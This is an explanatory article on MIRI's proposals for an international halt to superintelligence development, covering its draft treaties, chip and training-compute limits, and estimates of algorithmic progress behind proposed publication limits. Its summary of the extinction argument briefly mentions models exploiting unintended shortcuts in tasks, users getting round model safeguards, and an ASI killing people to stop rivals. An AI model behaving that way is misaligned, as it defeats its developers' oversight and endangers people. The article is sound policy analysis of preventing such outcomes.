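# MIRI's proposals to restrict publication of AI capabilities research

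## MIRI, its proposals and the terms they use

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to agree on an international halt to the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its proposals would limit AI chips and the size of the computations used to produce new AI systems. They would also restrict capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able or cheaper to train and run, and ban publication of the most dangerous part of it. Guarding only a system's model weights, the numbers that determine what it does, would keep that system out of the wrong hands, but anyone with enough chips could still use a published method to build a new one, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed. No state has adopted any of these proposals.

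MIRI was founded in 2000. For most of its history it worked on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that their makers intend, and on building up that field. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that MIRI began to shift towards policy and public communication in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. Both belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, and they note that their paper gives the team's views, not those of MIRI as a whole.

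MIRI's research agenda of May 2025 is the earliest of three documents that make the case for restricting publication. In September 2025 MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a draft treaty on the book's website, and in November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a longer draft agreement. The three differ in how firmly they propose restrictions. The agenda presents them as a possibility and lists questions about them, while the draft treaty would prohibit publication.

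### Weights, training and algorithms

An AI model of the current kind consists largely of its weights, which number hundreds of billions to trillions in the biggest systems. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well on its training data. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist of simple arithmetic steps on chips, called floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of capability.

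These terms have counterparts in a bakery developing a new bread. Training is like baking thousands of test loaves, changing the quantities a little each time, until the bread comes out right. The fuel the ovens burn in the process corresponds to the FLOP, and the finished recipe, with its exact quantities, corresponds to the weights. Inference is like baking from the recipe every morning. A rival who steals the recipe can make that bread. Publishing capabilities research is like publishing an article on how to find good recipes with a third of the test loaves. Even if no recipe is stolen, every rival can then develop new breads of its own, including rivals whose ovens used to be too small.

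Barnett and Scher use the term "algorithmic secrets" for techniques and insights that may significantly increase AI capabilities. These can leak when a spy steals a method that a company has kept private, or when a researcher publishes one. Security measures address theft, but addressing publication requires a publication limit, meaning a rule that bars, delays or requires review of the release of findings.

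MIRI wants limits on both chips and research because better algorithms and hardware would, over time, make it easier to train a potentially lethal AI. For this reason, MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the November agreement describes limits on large training runs as only a solid start.

### The premise about extinction

The proposals all rest on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds ASI with methods and understanding anything like today's. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) summarise the reasoning in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the November agreement. A model's behaviour emerges from training; engineers do not write it line by line. Nobody can read the weights well enough to know why a model made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Developers also fail at easier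 problems. Users can still craft inputs that get round a model's safeguards, and models exploit unintended shortcuts in their tasks. An ASI with the wrong goals might kill people deliberately to stop them from building a competitor, or kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Experts disagree about how likely this is. Scher and colleagues report that many put the chance of extinction at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has said 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Scher and colleagues think the risk is higher than these figures suggest, but they argue that 10% is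 already enough to justify stringent precautions, since the nuclear industry takes such precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

That argument starts from a modest probability and concludes that drastic measures of some kind are needed. It does not by itself justify a halt of several decades that includes a research ban. The authors must also claim that alignment is so hard that regulation, defensive technology or a short pause would leave most of the danger in place. They say openly that they do not fully defend their view of how hard alignment is.

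### The research agenda of May 2025

Barnett and Scher catalogue about 400 research questions and arrange them under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI.

MIRI favours the proposal it calls "Off Switch and Halt". The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. The Halt is a global moratorium that would use this capacity and last, possibly for decades, until the field has justified confidence that further progress will not end in catastrophe. It could have up to three stages: a response to an emergency, if there is one; a pause of months to years; and a long moratorium during which narrow systems, such as those for biology or medicine, could continue. MIRI concedes that the political will for a Halt does not exist, so for now it asks for the Off Switch, arguing that people who disagree about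 extinction can still agree that humanity should be able to stop AI development.

In the "US National Project" the American government takes increasing control of AI development at home, denies the technology to China and other rivals, and races to build ASI. Its aim is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead too large for any other country to challenge effectively. Barnett and Scher take this scenario from other writers, chiefly Leopold Aschenbrenner and Amodei, and reject it. "Light-Touch" is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies decide what to build and governments intervene little. "Threat of Sabotage" is a form of deterrence in which each great power keeps the other's AI weak by threatening to attack its projects, with anything from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres.

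MIRI rates each scenario on four dangers, including misuse and lock-in. Misuse here means people using AI to cause catastrophic harm, and lock-in means a lasting bad political order, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
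| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The authors assigned the ratings by judgement, without calculation. Roughly, they reason that if nobody can align an ASI, winning the race is worth nothing, and an American ASI is about as bad as a Chinese one. Light-Touch has the same problem and adds the open release of very capable models, against which defences may not keep up; their standard example is biological weapons. Sabotage could hold capabilities down for a while, but only as long as each side can see and reach the other's projects. Even if two powers stopped fearing each other, they might still rush to ASI for the money.

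The weakest entry in the table is probably the "low" for war in the first row. It fits a halt that all the major powers have accepted. But both treaty texts that MIRI's people later wrote allow military action against a state that tries to build ASI anyway, so the rating would be hard to defend if a state were determined to hold out. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their preferred option is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI, and is "not a complete strategy", since it leaves open what happens after the moratorium. Their appendix on likely disagreements begins with the assumption that a Halt is feasible at all. They say its technical feasibility could depend partly on finding mechanisms to restrict certain types of AI research.

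The agenda proposes restrictions on publication only tentatively. In the section on the short-term pause, Barnett and Scher write that governments and companies "may need to restrict what information can be published" so that malicious actors cannot misuse it. Their main concern is the riskiest algorithmic secrets. They observe that companies already leave more and more of these insights unpublished for commercial reasons. They add that the field probably neglects security for algorithms even more than security for weights, and they urge developers to improve algorithmic security.

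The rest of the passage consists of questions about how the Manhattan Project kept its information secure, which legal precedents apply, what protective measures would cost, and whether anything can limit the spread of a secret once it is out. The legal precedents listed are the handling of classified information, the Invention Secrecy Act, export controls on weapons technology, and prior restraint, which is censorship before publication. The agenda doesn't answer these questions, but it marks the whole topic as one of its priorities.

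More questions on the same subject turn up in other parts of the agenda:

- What could discourage research on algorithmic progress, or on distributed training, which spreads one training run over scattered machines? Rules, funding and changed social norms appear as examples.
- In what circumstances should someone limit the free release of models or of research findings, and by what means? This one comes up under the US National Project, as a matter of keeping the American lead as well as of proliferation.
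- What legal tools could prohibit or restrict certain AI research, at home and internationally?
- How much does algorithmic progress depend on having chips for experiments, and does cutting off chips make it go faster?

The last of these matters a great deal. If researchers need large numbers of chips to discover better methods, chip limits would already slow the discoveries, and a publication limit would add less. If a shortage of chips instead pushes researchers towards efficiency, chip limits would worsen the problem the publication limit is meant to solve. Barnett and Scher do not say which they expect, but they mention reasons why the problem might ease during a long moratorium: ideas may get harder to find, rogue groups may lack the resources to look for them, and years of private research may widen the gap between what the public knows and what the leading projects know.

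They also notice a drawback of secrecy unrelated to science. States can trust a halt, or deter each other, only if they can see what the other side is doing, and tight security hides that from everyone. Among other signs, Barnett and Scher suggest that governments watch for known experts who have stopped publishing. A general limit on publication would make this sign much less useful, because experts working on lawful projects would also have stopped publishing.

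The agenda does not set a rule on publication or specify which findings one would cover, who would decide, or how long a restriction would last. MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, an informal post from 2026, is firmer. It lists restricting the publication of algorithmic improvements alongside chip monitoring as one of the mechanisms that could make an international pause work. Someone who read only the later post would take the restriction as a recommendation, although Barnett and Scher wrote only "may need to" in the agenda.

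### The book and its treaty draft

Yudkowsky and Soares, who is MIRI's president, wrote a blunt book for the general public. The blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed it shortly before its release on 16 September 2025 and described a split over tactics among people worried about AI. Incrementalists think that moderation maintains good relations with academia, industry and government. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might respond if someone made the case without hedging.

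The book's best-known number is its suggested cap on unmonitored chips, which is eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI training. Anyone could own more, but only under international monitoring. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets the cap at the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A note in the draft describes this as twice the limit that the book mentions as clearly safe. Yudkowsky and Soares call the draft's numbers their best guesses, to be treated only as guesses.

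On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if powerful AI could ever be trained on widely available consumer hardware, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would become onerous and would fail sooner. They conclude that research into more powerful and efficient algorithms is "a lethal poison for humanity". They grant that no law can keep scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might set up an underground network to share results. They claim only that research "would slow down a lot if it were illegal". This is plausible, but they don't estimate how much "a lot" is, and a ban that halved the pace of progress would provide much less time than one that nearly stopped it.

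The treaty draft would require member states to refrain from sharing Banned Research, its category for work that nobody may do. Publishing and teaching are among the forms of sharing it lists. An International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would run the treaty under a 15-member council, with seats reserved for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law, and they expect that in practice their measures would be spread across several treaties. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page on the site, they present the measures as first-draft ideas, worked out with MIRI's technical governance team and outside advisers. They are less patient than Barnett and Scher, whose agenda mainly calls for humanity to preserve the option to halt. In a note to their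 treaty draft, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that governments might prefer this approach, but they advise against it because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not get much clearer before it is too late.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government that understood the danger would have no incentive to cheat on such a treaty, since building ASI would kill its own people too. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to try if leaders believed that AI had a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. For that case they propose pressure from a coalition of major powers, with military force as a last resort.

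The November agreement claims that a 10% risk of catastrophe should be enough to bring governments in, but a leader who also sees a 90% chance of gaining enormous power might sign the treaty and still cheat. Such a leader is much closer to a reckless gambler than to a government that considers building advanced AI suicidal. The treaty would be most stable if Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of catastrophe were widely shared, and the surveys that MIRI's own team cites show that most experts are less certain.

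### The agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues turned the treaty idea into a full draft agreement with commentary. It centers on the United States and China, which they consider essential because most frontier AI development happens there. The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other states would join later. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would do the work that the website's draft gives to the ISIA. This change makes the arrangement quicker to amend, but it also means that two governments initially control the rules, including those on what researchers may share.

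MIRI defends the research restrictions reluctantly, calling such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". It sees no alternative because AI improves through both larger computations and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. It wants the restrictions to be narrow and to leave room for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. It expects negligible damage outside AI but admits that the restrictions within AI must be somewhat broad. The drawbacks it acknowledges for the agreement as a whole include lost benefits from AI, some added risk of authoritarian abuse, the end of the American lead, possible leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets.

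In November 2025, MIRI researchers believed the agreement would be technically sufficient to forestall artificial superintelligence (ASI) if states implemented it then. They also warned that advances in AI capabilities or methods could undermine it, so their claim weakens the longer states wait. The restrictions would have no fixed end date. Conditions for lifting them might include strong controls on misuse and an alignment field that has a record of solving its problems over several years. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice.

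Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing, and propose to reach the agreement in stages. In MIRI's description, the United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start to track chips and AI research within its own borders. They would then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of major training runs, and after that negotiate limits that each side could verify. Binding restrictions on research would come only with the international agreement, near the end of the sequence. In the early stages, governments would track AI research, but researchers could still publish it.

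## What limits on chips and training runs would do

Under the agreement proposed in November 2025, states would cap the size of training runs and enforce the cap mainly by controlling chips. Chips are easier to control than software, which anyone can copy and hide. They are expensive physical objects made in a small number of factories, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, then check how its owner uses it.

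### Production

Article VI would put chip factories under monitoring coordinated by the CTB, the body that would run the agreement. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale until its owner installs it in a declared facility. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

This looks practical because the industry is concentrated. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the advanced processors at their core, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies make most of the special memory the chips need. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make all of these processors, though he called the figure speculative.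 Scher and colleagues caution that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

Member states could normally sell AI chips to one another, with the CTB tracking each sale. Selling the machines that make chips would need the consent of both the United States and China. A factory can produce chips for much longer than the few years a chip stays useful, so this stricter rule is meant to guard against a state that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. States outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor machines. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production, so that no member could stockpile chips for a "breakout", an attempt to reach ASI before anyone else can stop it.

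### Consolidation

Monitoring chip factories would not cover chips already in use. Newly made chips may soon outnumber the old ones, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total.

Article V would give each state 120 days to find every covered chip cluster on its territory, register it and bring it into a declared facility. A covered cluster is any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, if the chips are in the same place or connected fast enough to work together. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect almost all private individuals. Some academics' clusters would be near the limit, since MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

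Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Smaller clusters might have to move into a bigger facility, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would give the CTB 14 days' notice before moving any chips and would update their registers at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until the CTB had certified its destruction.

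Big clusters are hard to hide. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as the average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Satellite images can show the substations and transmission lines, and companies often announce their largest sites anyway. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

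To find small clusters, states would depend on mandatory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians, sting operations and whistleblowers. Sales records are incomplete, as the authors estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Domestic police work also can't establish whether a government is hiding chips itself. Scher described the worry that the United States and China might each "siphon a bit off to the side" before inspectors arrive, then assign some of their top scientists to a secret project.

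### Verification of use

The same chips can answer a chatbot's users or train a new model, and under Article VII inspectors would have to tell which is happening. They could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power use, heat and network traffic. Operators could also declare what their chips had computed, and inspectors could rerun a small part of that work elsewhere to check the results. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not verify.

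Another option is to slow down the connections between chips. In a typical large training run, groups of chips process different parts of the data and exchange updates to the weights after every step, which requires fast links. Inference needs very little communication between groups, so slow enough links would make large training runs very inefficient while still letting an operator run existing models. Scher said that basic details remain open, such as how big each group of chips should be and how slow the links should be, and he described verifying chip use as early-stage research.

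Controls built into the chips would be better. A chip could report its own workload, or run only with permission. But the chip's owner may be a government with skilled engineers and unlimited physical access to it, and current chips are not secure enough to withstand that. Scher and colleagues adopt Onni Aarne and colleagues' estimate that robust on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop. The estimate was over a year old when they adopted it, and they knew of no significant progress since it was made. Once the controls were developed, manufacturers would need more time to produce secure chips or refit old ones, and inspectors would have to be physically present until they did.

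Foreign inspectors would have less access to military and intelligence data centres, which would rely more on automated checks. Neither major power is likely to sign without some such concession. But a government could most easily hide a forbidden project in these data centres, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that rivals may be unable to gather intelligence inside military facilities.

The scheme is manageable only as long as inspectors can concentrate on training. If running an existing model were enough to do dangerous work, such as designing better AI, they would also have to monitor what people used models for. The longer governments wait, the more likely they are to need that extra monitoring. Scher and colleagues judged that models as of August 2025 did not obviously have that ability, but MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*,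 a companion piece, mentions anecdotal evidence that AI is significantly speeding up AI development inside companies.

A harsher agreement could avoid much of this work by destroying existing chips and closing the factories. A state that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues accept a shorter warning time because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and because access to chips gives states a reason to join.

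### The limits on training

Article IV sets the limits that this monitoring would enforce. They are stated in total FLOP, and the highest is 10^24.

- Above 10^24 FLOP, states would ban training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval in advance and would train under monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train without telling the CTB.
- For further training of models that predate the agreement, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP.

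In the middle band, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the facility would have to approve the run in writing. The CTB could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. The earlier treaty draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was more lenient, since it counted 30 days of silence from the agency as approval. Both texts allow exceptions, such as for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and these can include runs above 10^24 FLOP.

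The agreement presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is an attempt to build ASI, and it allows sanctions and military action in response to such attempts.

MIRI would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into training it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and afterwards it may be too late. A developer can estimate the computation in advance, in FLOP, and inspectors can check that estimate against the chips. Computation is only a rough measure of ability, because good data and algorithms can make a smaller training run produce a better model.

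The cap of 10^24 FLOP is low by current standards. A run of that size would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about four times as much computation. MIRI doesn't consider such models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it wants a safety margin, partly because it assumed methods would improve during the one or two years before the agreement took effect. It admits that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train an ASI, and calls the cap "a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP won't be enough with the methods and data available when the agreement begins.

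### Why 16 chips

A calculation by Scher and colleagues shows that the chip limit and the training limit depend on each other. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many in FP8, a less precise 8-bit format that developers also use for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, each chip performs about 990 trillion FP8 operations a second, and 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16.

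At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times larger, takes two years. Using FP8 would not reduce a developer's FLOP count, because the agreement counts every operation in full, even at lower precision.

Someone who stayed just within the chip limit would have to run the same 16 chips for two years to complete a forbidden training run. MIRI says that this would be longer than any previous training run and that someone might notice. Without the chip limit, the training limit would be very hard to enforce, because 1,000 unmonitored H100s could finish the same run in under two weeks.

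Scher and colleagues repeat the calculation for other sizes and add a schedule for registering the clusters:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
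| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The schedule contradicts Article V, which allows 120 days for all covered clusters. Here the authors expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to last until the second year. The longer period is probably more realistic, given what they say about finding small clusters, but it would leave time for a forbidden training run. Fifty H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight months, well before the search was due to end. The authors answer that most of the world's chips sit in relatively few large facilities, which inspectors would reach in the first days.

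The chip limit would also do much less to enforce the lower thresholds. Sixteen chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in a week, so the required reporting of medium-sized runs would depend largely on people obeying the law.

A lower chip limit would help with this but would be harder to enforce. In his August 2025 talk, Scher set the limit at eight H100-equivalents, which would double all the times for the largest unmonitored cluster. The November commentary mentions eight as a possible later revision but sets the limit at 16, partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. MIRI concedes that even at 16, inspectors probably could not monitor reliably. A higher training threshold would be easier to police, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI gave this little weight because an easily policed threshold is of no use if it permits dangerous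 models.

Distributed training threatens all of these limits, because the rules assume that a large run needs many chips with fast connections in one place.

### Models that already exist

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, and people all over the world have copies. No government can recall those copies, and the agreement doesn't require any to try. People could keep using these models, and companies could keep offering their existing closed ones.

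States would limit the modification of released models. Further training can make an old model considerably more capable because it builds on the original developer's training. Without a separate rule, someone could take a released model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and add nearly 10^24 more without crossing the main threshold. The cap on further training is therefore 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the main threshold, which still leaves enough to adapt a model to a particular job.

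Inspectors could enforce the cap in declared data centres in the same way as the other limits. Outside them, limits on hardware would give less protection. Under the proposal's assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, compared with two years for a forbidden run from scratch. A small lab could plausibly wait 73 days. The cap also covers only changes to the weights, so it would not apply to a new way of prompting an old model, which someone may find and which could make the model perform much better. The CTB would have to test for such improvements and adjust the rules.

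The approach also depends on nobody releasing a truly dangerous model before the agreement takes effect. If someone did, limits on further training would come too late, and states would need controls on running models, which the authors expect to be more invasive.

### Better methods on permitted hardware

Articles IV to VII limit how many chips people may use unmonitored and how many operations they may spend on training. They do not limit how much capability a developer can get from those operations, which has grown about threefold a year on the estimate MIRI cites. Inspectors would check that training runs above 10^22 FLOP use only approved methods, but they would not see the code for smaller runs.

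Suppose a lab with 16 H100s discovered a training method ten times as efficient as existing ones. It could then use just under 10^22 FLOP to train a model that would previously have taken nearly 10^23. Under the hardware rules alone, the lab would not have to report the run and could publish the method for everyone else with 16 chips to use.

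## Why better algorithms would weaken those limits

Scher and colleagues build their case for restricting research on gains like the tenfold one in that example. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the case is:

1. Developers can make AI more capable by using more computation or by using better methods and data.
2. Limits on chips and training runs restrain only the computation, so researchers would go on improving the methods.
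3. Better methods reduce the computation that any given capability requires, including a dangerous one.
4. Governments can monitor large clusters of chips. They may be unable to monitor consumer computers, and it would be wrong of them to try.
5. Therefore a halt that lasts must also restrict research, or dangerous AI will eventually need only hardware that governments cannot or should not monitor.

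Scher and colleagues call this a descriptive claim about what a halt would require, and someone who finds those requirements too burdensome could accept it as a reason to oppose the halt. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. He also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can take back a method once people know it, whereas governments can, with difficulty, track down chips that have spread too widely.

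MIRI sees three ways research could undermine the limits. Methods may improve steadily, as they have for more than a decade. A single invention may bring years of progress at once. Or researchers may find an approach that needs little computation from the start and does not rely on deep learning, the current approach of training large neural networks.

### Steady progress

Suppose that some fixed capability takes an amount of computation C0 today, and that better methods divide this amount by g every year. After t years, the computation needed is:

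C(t) = C0 / g^t

The formula also works for the number of chips, as long as the training run takes the same time. Under the November agreement, anyone could keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At g = 3, the figure MIRI uses in that agreement, a training run that first needed 16 H100s would need 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two, and less than one after about two and a half. At g = 6, a single H100 would be enough after about a year and a half, and at g = 16, after one year.

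After two and a half years of progress at g = 3, 16 H100s could take about six and a half weeks to match the result of a two-year run of 10^24 FLOP. After a little over four years, matching that result would take less than 10^22 FLOP, so the developer would not have to report the run.

This assumes that progress stays constant, which is not guaranteed, and 16 chips is not a known threshold for danger. If a dangerous model took 1,000 H100s today, the requirement would fall to 16 after 3.8 years at g = 3, or after 1.5 years at g = 16. An H100 is also an expensive data-centre chip, more powerful than the hardware in an ordinary home computer. If a home graphics card were a tenth as fast, the requirement would take another two years at g = 3 to fall from one H100 to one home card.

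### Estimates of the yearly gain

Nobody can measure g directly, because that would mean training models with the methods of ten years ago at today's scale. Researchers compare existing models instead. They need each model's release date, an estimate of its training computation, and a measure of its ability, usually a score on standard tests called benchmarks. Some researchers pick a level of ability, find the model that reached it with the least computation at each date, and draw a line through those points. Others fit a statistical model that relates ability to computation and time.

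Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the statistical approach to 230 models, using data from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, a figure MIRI's agreement relies on. They looked only at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The estimate is very uncertain, and a later calculation with updated data gave a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for the yearly factor.

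Anson Ho, the first author, has since criticised this work. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter article for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, he admits that his statistical model assumes all labs have equally good methods at a given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower because of this.

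Ho and other colleagues made another estimate in December 2025, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their main estimate was a sixfold gain a year, with intervals that ran from 2 to 50 depending on the family of models. Aaron Scher of MIRI objects that they used just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, for the crucial step of working out how much ability rises with computation.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, got much higher numbers by fitting trend lines to the models from 2023 to 2025 that took the least compute to train. He measured ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and calculated a separate rate for each level of the index. The median was a 16-fold gain a year. A weighted average, using weights he chose himself, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. His overall guess, after considering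 other people's work, is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

The rates for single levels ran from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and a critic in the comments took this as a sign that the method is unreliable. One inefficient model can distort the rate for a level. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less computation, though algorithms had not improved that much in a week. But when Scher left out Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44. He also compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later one scored higher and took about a tenth as much computation to train.

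Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the computation needed for an ability falls after a model first reaches it. Frontier progress is how fast better methods raise the ability of the best models, for a given growth in computation. Catch-up progress can be faster because later developers know that the ability is achievable and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation.

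During a halt, catch-up progress would determine how soon small groups could reproduce the abilities of the best models that existed when the agreement began. It would be a poor guide to when anyone could build an ASI, because there would be no stronger model to copy. As Ho points out, distillation reduces the compute needed for known abilities but does not open up higher ones. The risk of extinction therefore depends mainly on frontier progress, and putting 60 into the formula would not give a sound estimate of when ASI could arrive.

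Much of what these studies call algorithmic progress comes from better data, so Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, considers the name misleading. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models with different combinations of open recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in about three hours. Newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Using the newest of both reduced it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, which is less than the product of the two separate factors.

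Patel and Han used only public material, so their result roughly measures what open publication gave to anyone with a few chips. It may be an underestimate, because some improvements help only larger models and the experiment left out the later stages of training. If they are right that most of the gains came from data, a research restriction that covered only model designs and training procedures would miss most of the gains.

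Ho's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. With these estimates, the formula gives very different amounts of time:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Time from 16 H100s to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models | 1.57 | 6.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 | 2.5 years |
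| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 1.5 years |
| Ho's best guess | All training | 10 | 1.2 years |
| Scher, median | Catch-up progress | 16 | 1 year |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up progress | 57 | 8 months |

### Whether progress needs large computers

All the figures for real models come from years in which developers were using more and more chips. The agreement would prevent that growth, and methods might then improve more slowly even if nobody restricted research. Some methods may help only in large training runs, and researchers may need large experiments to find good methods. If either effect is strong, chip limits would already achieve much of what MIRI wants from a research restriction.

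Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for gains that depend on scale. They trained small models with and without some of the main innovations of the past decade and found that most of the innovations saved little computation. Even with estimates from other papers for innovations they could not test, the total saving was less than 100-fold, compared with the estimate by Ho and colleagues of about 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

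Their explanation is that the biggest innovations save more computation as training runs grow. They compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced after 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that size, the switch to transformers reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of data adds a factor of 3.7, and all the other innovations together add only 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,400, much closer to the older estimate.

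This is good evidence against a simple reading of MIRI's threefold figure. If most past progress came from using two innovations at an ever larger scale, freezing the scale would remove much of it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

But "small" in the study is far below anything the agreement would restrict. The total gain is less than 100-fold at about 10^15 FLOP, which 16 H100s get through in less than a tenth of a second. Gains in the thousands appear at around 10^22 FLOP, the top of the range that the agreement would leave unreported. A group with 16 chips would therefore keep nearly all the benefit of known innovations and miss only the further savings from still larger runs.

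The numbers for 2023 are also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at up to about 10^18 FLOP, and Ho calls it heroic to extrapolate five orders of magnitude from there. He adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

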